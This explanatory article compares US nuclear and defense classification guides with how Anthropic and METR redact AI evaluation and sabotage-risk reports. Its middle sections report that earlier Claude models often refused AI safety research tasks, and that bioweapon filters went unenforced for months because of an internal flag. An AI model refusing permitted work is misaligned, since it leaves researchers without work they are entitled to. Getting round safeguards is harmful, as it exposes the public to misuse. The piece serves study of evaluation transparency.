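# Classification guides and sanitization review as models for publishing AI evaluation reports

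## What classification guides and sanitization reviews are

AI developers, government institutes and private testing groups test AI models for dangerous abilities and publish reports on what they find. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it, such as breaking into a computer network or growing a pathogen. Testers usually try hard to bring out the model's full ability, using special prompts, software tools and sometimes extra training, because a casual test could miss what a determined user would find. They call this elicitation. An evaluation report is any written account of such a test, for example a system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a new model), a risk report or a report by an outside tester.

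Readers of an evaluation report need enough detail to judge whether the test was any good, but the same details can help someone misuse the model. Suppose a tester finds that a model can correct mistakes in a laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus. The test questions and answers would teach some virology to a reader who might misuse it, and the prompt that got past the model's refusals would work for anyone who copied it. Even the score carries some risk, since an attacker who sees a high one may decide the model is worth the effort. The risk of harm from spreading true information is called an information hazard.

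AI evaluators mostly settle these questions from scratch for each report. Nuclear and defense agencies in the United States have faced similar questions since the 1940s, and they settle many of them in advance. A classification guide lists the details that need protection, and the agencies check individual documents against it. In a sanitization review, a reviewer removes or rewrites the protected details in a document so that the agency can publish the rest.

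### What a guide classifies

The Energy Department's rules on nuclear secrets, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define a classification guide as "a written record of detailed instructions" that an appropriate authority has approved and that states explicitly whether specific information is classified (10 C.F.R. § 1045.30). A guide usually covers one system, plan, project or program. It gives the level and legal category of each classified item, and for one of the categories it also gives how long the protection lasts. Each entry is called an element of information, or a topic in Energy Department guides.

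A guide has to be specific because someone with a draft needs to know which facts about uranium enrichment, for example, may stay in. A general instruction to be careful with the subject wouldn't tell them. The same regulations contain some starting presumptions, which are broader than real guide entries but illustrate how officials separate classified from unclassified information. Officials presume that a general description of how a plant produces nuclear material is unclassified, but that details of the critical steps are classified. They also presume that the yield range of a US nuclear test (such as "less than 20 kilotons") is unclassified and that the detailed design of a nuclear explosive is classified. Agencies must limit even unclassified Energy Department guides to people with a need to know.

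A guide classifies information, not the paper memo, email or slide deck that carries it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines information as facts, data or knowledge, apart from any medium. The Department of Energy (2018) calls the carrier "matter", a term it substituted for "document" when it rewrote the rules. A memo is classified only because it contains or reveals a classified fact, so one decision about a fact applies to every memo and email in which it appears.

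Declassification takes two forms. Officials can decide that a fact no longer needs protection, or that a particular memo no longer contains any protected fact. Unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, though the department will consider declassifying the information if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough.

Unclassified facts can also become classified in combination. Two unclassified facts may form a classified statement when a writer joins them in a particular way, which the regulations call association. In compilation, a large collection of harmless items may merit classification because of how someone selected or arranged them, or because the collection is so complete. A reviewer who only checks a document sentence by sentence can therefore miss classified information.

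### Two bodies of law

The legal category in a guide entry records which of two bodies of law protects the information. A statute protects Restricted Data. According to *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a Department of Energy booklet for government document reviewers, the first Atomic Energy Act created the category in 1946. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have since declassified or moved to another category. In 1954 Congress split off a category called Formerly Restricted Data for facts about the military use of the weapons, which are still classified despite the name.

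National Security Information is classified under a presidential order, currently Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009). It covers eight broad subjects, including military plans, intelligence sources, scientific matters relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction.

The two regimes differ most in how classification begins and ends. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified from the start, until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. Under Obama's order, information is unclassified until an authorized official decides otherwise. That official must also name a date or event on which the protection ends. If the official can't determine an earlier date, the period is ten years, which the official can extend to 25, with narrow exceptions such as the identity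 of a confidential human source. Restricted Data has no set end date and stays classified until an authorized person acts to release it.

The order applies only to information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The Atomic Energy Act also covers private work, although only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing. An AI company's own results from a biology test would normally fall outside both regimes. An evaluator who used a classification guide would therefore be adopting a working method without the criminal penalties that back it.

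Both regimes are still in force, although presidents do replace these orders. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system, the office's director, Michael Thomas, described Executive Order 13526 as the source of the current rules.

The Department of Energy nearly gave its nuclear regulations an expiry date the same summer. In May 2026 it issued a rule that would have ended Part 1045, which defines a guide, on July 13, 2031 unless the Secretary extended it. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) argued that officials review regulations properly only when the regulations will otherwise lapse. The department withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was to take effect, after receiving adverse comments, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws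 Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The government's online Code of Federal Regulations flagged Part 1045 as recently changed that month, probably because of this episode, but the contents list for July 13 has no expiry section, and the definitions section shows no amendment after June 2023. An identical proposal was still pending when the law firm wrote, so the department could still adopt the expiry date.

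### The three levels

Both bodies of law use the same three levels, each defined by the damage that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

| Level | Test for Restricted Data | Test for National Security Information |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | The information is vital to national security, and disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage to it | Disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security |
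| Secret | Disclosure could cause serious damage to national security | The same |
| Confidential | Disclosure could cause undue risk to the common defense and security | Disclosure could cause damage to national security |

In every case, the responsible official must be able to identify or describe the harm. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs classifying, the official must leave it unclassified. Obama's order adds that officials who are in doubt between two levels must choose the lower one. Both regimes forbid classifying information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

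The tests are still imprecise. No numerical threshold separates "serious" damage from "exceptionally grave" damage, and two careful people could easily disagree about a given fact. This seems to be a large part of the case for guides, which let a few officials apply the test once and record the answer for everyone else to look up.

### Original and derivative classification

The first of these jobs is original classification, the initial decision that information is classified. An official with the power to make that decision is called an original classification authority. The President, the Vice President, and agency heads and others whom the President designates have this power and can delegate it in writing. Obama's order limits delegation to the minimum the system needs.

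The second job is derivative classification, which means applying a decision that already exists, in a guide or a marked source document, to a new document. A derivative classifier who works from a guide does not weigh the damage again. For Restricted Data, the regulations use the term "initial determination" where the order uses original classification, but the division of labor is much the same. When the Department of Energy rewrote the rules, it renamed its Restricted Data Classifiers "RD Derivative Classifiers" to make clear that all their decisions are derivative.

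Few people make original classification decisions. In a review of its guidance, the Department of Energy (2022) counted ten original classification authorities, including those at the National Nuclear Security Administration, its nuclear weapons arm. One of the ten, the director of the Office of Classification, made almost all the original decisions. The department also had 276 certified derivative classifiers, and the weapons arm had another 258. These figures appear in an account of headquarters training, so they may well leave out the laboratories and field sites.

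If a derivative classifier for Restricted Data finds no guide entry or marked source that fits, the Code of Federal Regulations does not allow them to decide the classification themselves. The question goes first to the agency official who manages the program, who may know of other guidance, and then to the director of the Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance already covers the information. If it does not, the director must report a new decision within 90 days of receiving the material, and should add that decision to a guide where appropriate. In the meantime, everyone treats the material as at least Secret.

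In 2022 the Department of Energy maintained 128 classification guides. Of these, 88 contained National Security Information topics, 3,374 in all, or about 38 per guide. The true number of entries is higher, because the review did not count Restricted Data topics. Still, the average suggests that a single guide has roughly a few dozen entries on one subject, which a small team could manage to write.

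### Sanitization review

A guide tells a reviewer which facts need protection. It does not by itself produce a document that the public can read, and sanitization review is the step that does. The reviewer goes through a protected document, finds the details that the guide protects, and takes them out or rewrites them. (In computer security, "sanitization" usually means wiping a disk or other storage medium so that nobody can recover the data. That is a separate procedure with no bearing on how a report reads.)

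A reviewer can redact a passage, which means removing it, or rewrite it in less detail, which is often better for the reader. Suppose a guide protects the exact yield of a nuclear test but allows the range to be published. The reviewer could black out the figure or replace it with "less than 20 kilotons". Both protect the exact yield, but the replacement also tells the reader the range.

The regulations for Restricted Data don't define sanitization, but they do specify who may do it. If the new version is not for public release, a derivative classifier may remove the protected portions, provided that the classifier's own agency wrote the document and marked it portion by portion, and that an authorized person checks what is left. The Code of Federal Regulations gives a derivative classifier no authority to prepare a version for the public. That document must go to the Energy Department or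 to an official with delegated authority (the Defense Department can also handle Formerly Restricted Data). The regulations give no reason for the stricter rule, though an obvious one is that information can't be taken back once it is published.

Authors can reduce the work by planning for publication from the start. When it is important to give the public as much information as possible, the regulations direct them to put the protected details in a separate classified addendum. Obama's order calls for the same arrangement, whenever practicable, if classified information makes up only a small portion of a document.

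## How AI evaluators decide what to withhold today

AI evaluators have no classification guide to consult. The company that owns the model usually decides which passages of a report to cut, and sometimes an outside group reads the full text and comments on the cuts. Most of the documented cases involve Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews developers' safety arguments. This record is narrow and probably makes current practice look better than it is, because companies that show nobody their redactions leave little to document.

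### Anthropic's pilot report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4, meaning the risk that the model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) redacted some text from the public version because it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and other text because it would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit didn't justify. METR saw all the redacted text, as did Anthropic's technical staff and an internal review group called the Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic asked METR and the review group to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

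METR began its official review on August 20, 2025, with a draft that included the proposed redactions and the text that would replace them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria for judging the redactions:

1. Scope: the general nature and extent of the redactions.
2. Justification: whether METR agrees with the publicly stated reasons for them.
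3. Balance: whether they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether any of them bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR wrote that it "was asked" to use these criteria, presumably by Anthropic, so the company under review may have helped choose them. They still seem sensible, and METR used them again in 2026.

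METR found Anthropic's redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. METR thought this valuable, and confirmed it publicly, because it gave readers some assurance that the redactions didn't affect the rest of the text.

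METR also agreed that the redacted material fell under the two stated reasons, and judged that publishing it would have done little or nothing for transparency or safety. But it discussed the two reasons together and didn't say which applied to each redaction, so readers can't tell how much of the missing text would help someone misuse a model and how much would help a competitor.

The materiality criterion led to the one change that METR reports. Anthropic had redacted the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that the later Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. This evidence included an estimate of "effective compute", the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize what it had cut. In the final version,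 Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute behind Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed, but it left out the estimate and the details themselves. METR thought that was right, although these were the only redactions whose content mattered to its assessment of the report's claims.

Anthropic's summary tells the reader much less than a nuclear reviewer does by replacing an exact yield with "less than 20 kilotons", which is still a fact about the explosion. From the summary, readers learn only that an estimate exists and that METR has seen it. They have to trust METR about what the estimate implies, and METR could not directly verify it. A range or an upper limit might have protected the exact figure about as well while letting readers check part of the argument.

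### Five labelled redactions

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. This time the company attached a footnote to each redaction. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to "intellectual property protection" and the fifth to "public safety reasons".

METR applied its four criteria and broadly accepted the labels, with two quibbles. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR would have labelled the remaining redaction "public safety and operational security". The second quibble matters because a reader might accept one of these reasons more readily than the other. "Public safety" suggests that the passage could help someone harm the public, while "operational security" suggests that it could help someone get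 past the company's own defenses.

METR judged that disclosing any of the five passages would have downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside, but it didn't identify the passage, and may not have been free to. Readers therefore know that Anthropic redacted slightly too much, but they can't ask for the missing information because they don't know which passage it was in.

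Anthropic seems not to have acted on these comments right away. METR sent it a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. The companion version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised report, has the same five redactions, two quibbles and remark about the partly releasable passage, though METR may have carried the paragraphs over without rechecking them. In 2025, however, a comment from METR led to new text. In both cases METR could recommend changes, but Anthropic made the decision.

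### Evidence left out of the report

Anthropic also withheld evidence by leaving it out of the report, with no black bar or footnote to mark the omission. It sometimes disclosed these omissions. In the pilot report, Anthropic said that it had given METR further documentation on how it ruled out that Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's capability thresholds, and that it was not including that documentation.

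Private material played a larger part in 2026. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and dropped or softened several criticisms because of the answers. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse tasks related to AI safety research. METR objected that this meant little without more analysis of the cause, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. The review discloses this exchange but leaves out Anthropic's explanation.

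On another test, Anthropic had withheld the model's performance because it didn't think the test had brought out the model's full ability. When METR asked, Anthropic confirmed that the performance was low. The company then added information to its March 3 draft, which suggests that the result never needed much protection. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to include or exclude each piece of private information, so the four criteria covered only the five marked passages.

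The clearest example is METR's next review, from May 2026. It covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. The main evidence that it couldn't was an internal survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model met the relevant threshold, according to Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, but the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey itself.

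The result looked different once Anthropic showed METR the questions. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most pessimistic answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. As METR pointed out, an employee who chose it could have meant anything from 0 to 50 percent. Five employees had first given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, so METR concluded that "none of the participants" was inaccurate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

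METR printed all of these details in its review. Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information before publication and removed nothing, so the wording of the answers was apparently safe to publish. Comparing the full draft with the public version would not have revealed the omission, because the details were in neither. A classification guide might not have revealed it either, since a guide lists what to protect, not what a report must contain. But a guide could have established in advance that survey questions are publishable, which would have left Anthropic no security reason to omit them.

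### Cuts to METR's own reports

Outside reviewers who read confidential material also have to decide what to leave out of their own reports. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review before METR published it. METR had an informal understanding that this check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. In October 2025, Anthropic made no changes.

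The 2026 terms gave Anthropic more formal power. It could redact sensitive information, though METR could disclose that it had made redactions, and it could veto publication of the review altogether. A veto would have been hard to hide because METR was free throughout to tell the public that a review was under way. In March, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR reported the change in an appendix and wrote that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. It wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. Anthropic still had the veto in the May review, but it neither used it nor redacted anything.

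In 2025, METR made cuts to an earlier report, on OpenAI's model GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed them in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working through a problem), some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1, and additional details and specific language about an "assurance checklist". The checklist is a set of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm, such as that METR's access to the model is good enough to get close to the best performance the developer has seen internally. Sato wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report not meant as a robust form of formal oversight. In the comment, Sato did not give reasons for the individual cuts.

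METR handled the same kind of checklist differently two or three months later. In its October 2025 review, it printed the full list of assumptions it had put to Anthropic and withheld only the company's answers. There may have been a good reason for the difference, such as different terms with the two companies. But a guide could settle once, for both reports, whether the questions on a checklist are sensitive.

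The problem grows with the number of companies. In 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it also received nonpublic information, such as how the companies used those models internally. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on negotiating the agreements, says the work included a private report for each company as well as the public one. Like the classified addendum that US regulations recommend, the private reports put sensitive details in a separate document. What METR could publish presumably depended on its terms with four competing companies, and one company may consider a detail secret that another is happy to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed tiers for sharing evaluation details,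 but METR's reviews of Anthropic don't refer to them.

### An incident redacted in full

Anthropic published another risk report on August 14, 2026, and this time one of its own models commented on the redactions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic let an instance of Claude Mythos 5 read the company's code, internal documents and Slack channels, and asked it to look for anything the draft got wrong, left out or redacted without good reason. The review took 24 minutes. Claude first acknowledged its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then called the section it had reviewed candid and largely faithful.

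Claude also made three criticisms, one of them about a redaction. Anthropic had cut an entire incident that Claude judged among the most informative about model alignment (roughly, whether models behave as their developers intend). Claude argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said that, with more time, two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, one about an overly reassuring section and the other about a faulty mechanism for keeping certain data out of training. The redacted incident was not one of the two, and it stayed out of the report.

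A company's own model is an odd choice of reviewer, and 24 minutes is a short time for a review. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check whether a useful abstracted version was possible. Still, Claude's objection was more specific than METR's in March, because it identified a particular cut and proposed an alternative. Claude also seems to have had wider access to internal records than METR describes having. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that can request an outside review of these reports, had not requested one.

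The missing incident makes the rest of the report harder to interpret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) viewed the company moderately favorably because it had disclosed so many embarrassing failures. But thezvi reached that view by assuming that the redacted failures wouldn't change it much, and thought the missing incident might be worse than the ones Anthropic described.

Some of the published failures were serious. In one, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that Anthropic explained the mechanism, a flag for internal use that switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic therefore published the cause of one safeguard failure in detail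 but cut another incident completely. It may, for example, have already closed the gap in its filters but not whatever the other incident exposed. A written entry on incidents, with a rule for what to publish before and after a fix, would let readers see whether the reason was something like that.

### How the cases compare

The table covers the cases in which someone has described particular cuts or omissions.

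| Case | Who decided | Stated grounds | Were the cuts marked? | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's GPT-5 report, 2025 | METR, in a review before publication | None in Sato's comment | Sato listed them in the comment | METR judged the effect on its own conclusions |
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Anthropic | Misuse; commercial sensitivity | Yes, at each place | METR and an internal Anthropic team |
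| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | Anthropic | Intellectual property (four); public safety (one) | Yes, each with a footnote | METR |
| METR's review of that report, March 2026 | METR, during Anthropic's publication review | To reveal less about scale and training | METR disclosed the change in an appendix | METR judged the effect on its own conclusions |
| Automated research section of Anthropic's risk report, February 2026 | Anthropic | None, since it omitted the evidence and redacted nothing for METR to judge | No | METR saw some of the evidence but did not judge the omissions |
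| Incident in Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic | None in The Next Web's account | Claude's published review disclosed it | Claude Mythos 5 |

Some withholding practices are fairly stable. Anthropic repeatedly cites misuse or public safety, as well as commercial value, as its reasons. The 2025 pilot report and METR's own 2026 review both left out details of how Anthropic scaled up and trained a new model, but both times METR could tell the public in general terms what it had concluded from those details. Anthropic and METR could, with little change, turn this into a guide entry that withholds the figures but discloses that a reviewer has seen them and what the reviewer concluded.

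The marking of redactions is less consistent. METR praised Anthropic in 2025 for showing where each cut fell, and the footnotes of early 2026 also gave a reason for each one. But the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report replaces one appendix's title with "[Appendix redacted]". That appendix comes between one on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), which may hint at its subject. METR's May review covered a different part of the report.

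These cases also differ from government classification because some of the information was withheld for commercial reasons. Four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report were commercial, whereas government officials classify information to protect national security and may not do so to restrain competition. Anthropic may have a legitimate interest in protecting its training methods. But an AI guide copied from a government one would have no entry for most of what Anthropic redacted, and a guide that put trade secrets and dangerous biology under one heading would make it easy to pass off trade secrets as dangerous biology. The separate labels of 2026 are an improvement in this respect.

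METR's four criteria are useful, but like the government's damage tests, they require someone to judge each passage afresh, whereas a classification guide would record the answers. METR applied the criteria after Anthropic had chosen its redactions, and it published a verdict on the redactions as a whole with a few remarks on individual ones. An evaluator deciding whether to publish an estimate of effective compute can learn from these reviews that METR once thought it reasonable to withhold one, but little about how precise a figure would be safe to publish or how long the estimate needs protecting.

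METR's reviews give no end date for any redaction. By August 2026 Anthropic was describing an internal model more capable than Mythos 5, which suggests that compute figures for the much older Opus 4 were less useful to a competitor than they had been the previous October. Under Obama's order, an official classifying the information would have had to set a date or event for ending its protection.

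## How a classification guide is written

A guide entry for compute estimates would need to state how precise a published figure may be, why a more precise one would be harmful, and when the protection ends. US defense officials have a set procedure for writing entries like this. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a manual that took effect on January 17, 2025, divides the work into 13 steps:

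1. Read the manual.
2. Check that the information is eligible for classification.
3. Look for existing guides on the same or similar subjects.
4. Analyze what gives the country an advantage.
5. Identify the specific items that need protection.
6. Give the reason for classifying each item.
7. Set its level.
8. Set how long the protection lasts.
9. Identify unclassified items that still need controlled handling.
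10. Add notes that explain each classified item.
11. Write the guide.
12. Coordinate with other organizations.
13. Fill in the form that registers the guide in a central index.

Steps 2 to 5 are about choosing what to protect, and most of the others are about setting out the entries.

### Choosing what to protect

The writer first checks that the information falls within Obama's order and that no other official has classified it already. The writer then searches the central index for related guides. Several organizations may work on one weapon, and if their guides treat the same fact differently, their staff won't know which guide to follow.

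The U.S. Army's 2006 *Classification Management Tutorial* recommends that a working group of security and counterintelligence staff, engineers, operators, logistics staff and the program's manager write the guide. It warns that the process is "mentally challenging, tedious and labor intensive", and advises the group to keep a separate record of its reasons, which should reduce later challenges to the guide.

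Step 4 includes a survey of what people already know. The Department of Defense tells writers to consult technical and intelligence specialists and find out:

- what anyone, at home or abroad, has published or openly knows
- what Americans know but have not published
- what friendly and unfriendly countries know but have not published
- how much foreigners know about the unpublished American work.

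There is little point in protecting a fact that is already in textbooks, but the survey can also show a finer distinction, between published facts and the practical knowledge needed to use them. In the chapter on chemical and biological defense in the Department of Energy's *Historical Records Declassification Guide* (2005), officials noted that the formulas of traditional chemical warfare agents and the traditional methods of making them were widely available. But carrying out the reactions often took specialized knowledge, materials and equipment, so officials thought that avoiding unnecessary release of such details still gave some security. (The department deleted the chapter's entries before releasing the guide, so the public can read only the reasoning behind them.) An AI evaluator reporting on a virology test would face much the same distinction.

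The writer next works out what advantage the program gives the United States and which details that advantage depends on. An appendix to the Department of Defense manual has ten groups of questions for this purpose.

To assess lead time, the writer of a classification guide asks how long the work took, which details would have let the program reach its goal sooner, and how long those details can stay secret. The writer also asks whether merely knowing how far the United States has progressed would prompt another country to speed up. An AI evaluator could ask nearly the same questions about an elicitation method, such as how many weeks the testers needed to find it and how many a reader would save. The question about prompting others to act also applies to scores, since a high score may attract attackers.

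The writer asks how knowledge of a vulnerability would help an enemy, and whether the vulnerability can be kept secret or is inherent in the system. The U.S. Army's *AR 380-5 Appendix G Security Classification Guide Preparation* gives an example in its sample guide for an imaginary missile system. The system uses radar, and everyone in the field knows that some enemy missiles home in on radar signals. The sample guide therefore leaves the existence of this threat unclassified but classifies the degree of the system's vulnerability as Secret.

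The writer asks whether an association between the program and something harmless, such as a company or a published fact, would reveal anything secret. For example, officials can't classify an unmodified commercial product, even if it is a critical part of a secret weapon. But they can classify the fact that a particular weapon uses a particular circuit, which might reveal the frequency the weapon operates on. The 2025 questions also cover whether the capability is susceptible to "data aggregation from artificial intelligence".

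The writer also has to ask whether anyone can effectively protect the information, for how long, and whether some other precaution would work as well. Secrecy may even be the wrong choice. For example, the writer may have to ask whether to publish a weapon's performance as a show of force or classify it to hide the weapon's weaknesses.

A checklist follows the questions. It lists 107 kinds of detail that might need protection, from a missile's center of gravity to its maintenance cycle. Eight of them concern testing: dates, location, objectives, raw and analyzed output, plans, required equipment or personnel, results, and schedule. Most of these would apply to an AI evaluation with little change.

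An AI evaluator would find the survey harder to copy. Writers of defense guides can ask intelligence specialists what other countries know. A private evaluator can search the published literature but usually can't find out what a hostile government or terrorist group has worked out on its own, so its judgments about lead time would be less certain.

By step 5 the writer should have a list of specific items. The Department of Defense warns that if the descriptions are too vague, derivative classifiers will interpret them for themselves and protect too much or too little. The program then still decides document by document, despite having a guide.

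### Limits on what officials may classify

An item can pass all of these questions and still not qualify for classification, because the tests of describable damage and significant doubt also apply. The Department of Defense expects the original classification authority to be ready to describe the damage in writing if, for example, someone challenges the decision, requests the information under the Freedom of Information Act or raises it in court.

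The bans on hiding mistakes, avoiding embarrassment and restraining competition apply to keeping information classified as well as to classifying it. Defense officials also may not use classification to conceal violations of law, to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection, or to cover basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Energy Department officials work under similar bans, and the Code of Federal Regulations adds two more. They may not choose an improper classification level to restrict access, and they may not withhold information that concerns only the physical environment or public or worker health and safety.

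Most of these bans depend on an official's motive, which makes them hard to enforce. The duty to describe the damage seems a more practical check, because an official who wants to hide a failed test has to explain how news of the failure would help an enemy. Sometimes it would, as when a missile fails against a certain countermeasure. The failure embarrasses the missile's makers, but it also exposes a weakness that an official can properly classify. The same goes for an AI safeguard that fails a test. A rule against hiding embarrassment wouldn't settle whether to publish the failure, but a written description of the harm would at least give a reviewer something to examine.

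### The Energy Department's criteria and presumptions

The director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification follows different steps for new nuclear information. The director first checks the grounds on which classification is forbidden, then consults a set of presumptions, and finally applies seven criteria from the Code of Federal Regulations.

One criterion is whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to a knowledgeable observer, that classifying it would cast doubt on the credibility of the whole system. Four concern harm. The director considers whether publication would:

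- help someone develop countermeasures to a US weapon or otherwise jeopardize it
- significantly help a potential adversary acquire or improve a nuclear capability
- help terrorists build a nuclear weapon, produce nuclear material or use it in an attack
- damage foreign relations.

Under the other two criteria, the director considers whether publication would benefit the public, taking into account its value for discussion, education and economic growth, and whether it would make a government program cheaper or more acceptable to the public. The regulations assign no weights to the criteria, so two directors could reasonably disagree.

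The presumptions give the director a starting point. The regulations list six areas that officials generally presume to be Restricted Data and 14 that they generally presume to be unclassified. Many of these can be paired:

| Subject | Presumed classified | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if useful mainly for weapon design | Most properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure |
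| Reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors don't share or need | Civilian power reactors, except uranium enrichment technology |
| Weapon safety and security | Vulnerability to sabotage or unauthorized use | The fact that weapons have safety features such as fire-resistant parts |
| Weapon performance | Specific yields, capabilities and deployments | Generic effects of nuclear weapons |

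Basic science, including biology and medicine, is presumed unclassified too. The director can depart from a presumption, but anyone arguing for a different answer has to explain what makes the case unusual.

Defense Department writers look mainly for details that give the United States an advantage. The Energy Department's criteria also cover details that could help terrorists, who can do great harm without matching any American capability. Defense officials can consider this kind of harm too, since weapons of mass destruction are among the subjects in Obama's order, but it isn't the focus of their questions. The worry about an AI biology evaluation is usually that it could help someone do this kind of harm.

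The Energy Department also considers the public benefit of publishing, while the Defense Department's questions hardly mention any benefit from disclosure apart from the show of force. An evaluation report exists largely to inform people outside the company, so a guide for such reports would need something like the Energy Department's test. Otherwise its writers could list every harm from publishing a detail without considering what readers would lose if it were left out.

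### Setting out the entries

Once officials have chosen the items, they put them in a table with one row for each element of information. Each element has to be specific enough for a derivative classifier to apply without consulting the office that wrote the guide. For example, "maximum range of the missile" is about right, while "performance of the missile" would be too broad.

The next column gives the level, which must be Top Secret, Secret, Confidential, Unclassified or CUI (controlled unclassified information). To help officials choose, the Department of Defense describes the three kinds of damage as effects on a program. As a rough guide, Confidential fits a loss that would stop the program from performing at least one primary function, Secret fits the loss of a significant proportion of those functions, and Top Secret fits a catastrophic loss of an operation, capability or service.

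In 2006 the U.S. Army used a longer checklist. A working group started at Confidential, kept checking higher levels even after an item qualified, and chose the highest level that fit. In one example, a group considered weaknesses in the guidance system of a smart munition. Disclosure would compromise a future capability, which was enough for Confidential. It would also limit the effectiveness of forces and might require major changes to the weapon, which made the information Secret. The group stopped there because the munition was tactical, not strategic.

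A checklist makes officials consider the same points each time, and it leaves a record that someone else can check. The general who circulated the method called it a way of making "an objective decision about a subjective issue". That seems too strong, because the tutorial leaves each organization to define several key terms, such as "critical information".

#### No ranges

A classification guide may not give a level as a range, such as "Unclassified to Secret", or use a phrase such as "at a minimum". With a range, the user knows that the level varies but not what it depends on. If the level depends on the circumstances, the Department of Defense requires a separate entry for each level that states the exact circumstances in which it applies.

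This rule is stricter than earlier practice. In 2006 the U.S. Army still allowed ranges if the remarks explained when each level applied. In its sample missile guide, the U.S. Army marked the rocket's thrust Confidential and then qualified this in the remarks: a thrust figure stated alone was unclassified unless it was the maximum achieved in flight. Under the 2025 rules, a writer would have to split this into separate entries:

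| Element of information | Level |
|---|---|
| A thrust figure stated alone, other than the maximum achieved in flight | Unclassified |
| The maximum thrust achieved in flight | Confidential |
| Thrust in terms of time from ignition or launch | Confidential |

The split version is longer, but a hurried reader is less likely to misread it. The writer also has to decide what the level depends on, which they could avoid by giving a range.

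The thrust table includes an unclassified entry, and a good guide has many of these. The Department of Defense requires each table to include information on what is not classified. Without these entries, a cautious reviewer might cut ordinary details. A document still needs a separate review before public release, even if the guide lists everything in it as unclassified.

#### Reason, end date and controls

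The reason column cites the subject in Obama's order that covers the item, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources. It shows that the order allows the item to be classified, but not what harm officials fear from disclosing it.

If officials choose an event to end classification, others must be able to verify it independently. Officials also set a latest date, since the event may never happen. The length of classification depends on how long the information stays sensitive, not on its level. The time of a planned attack might be Top Secret for a few days, while a Confidential manufacturing detail might need years. Officials can also schedule a drop to a lower level before classification ends.

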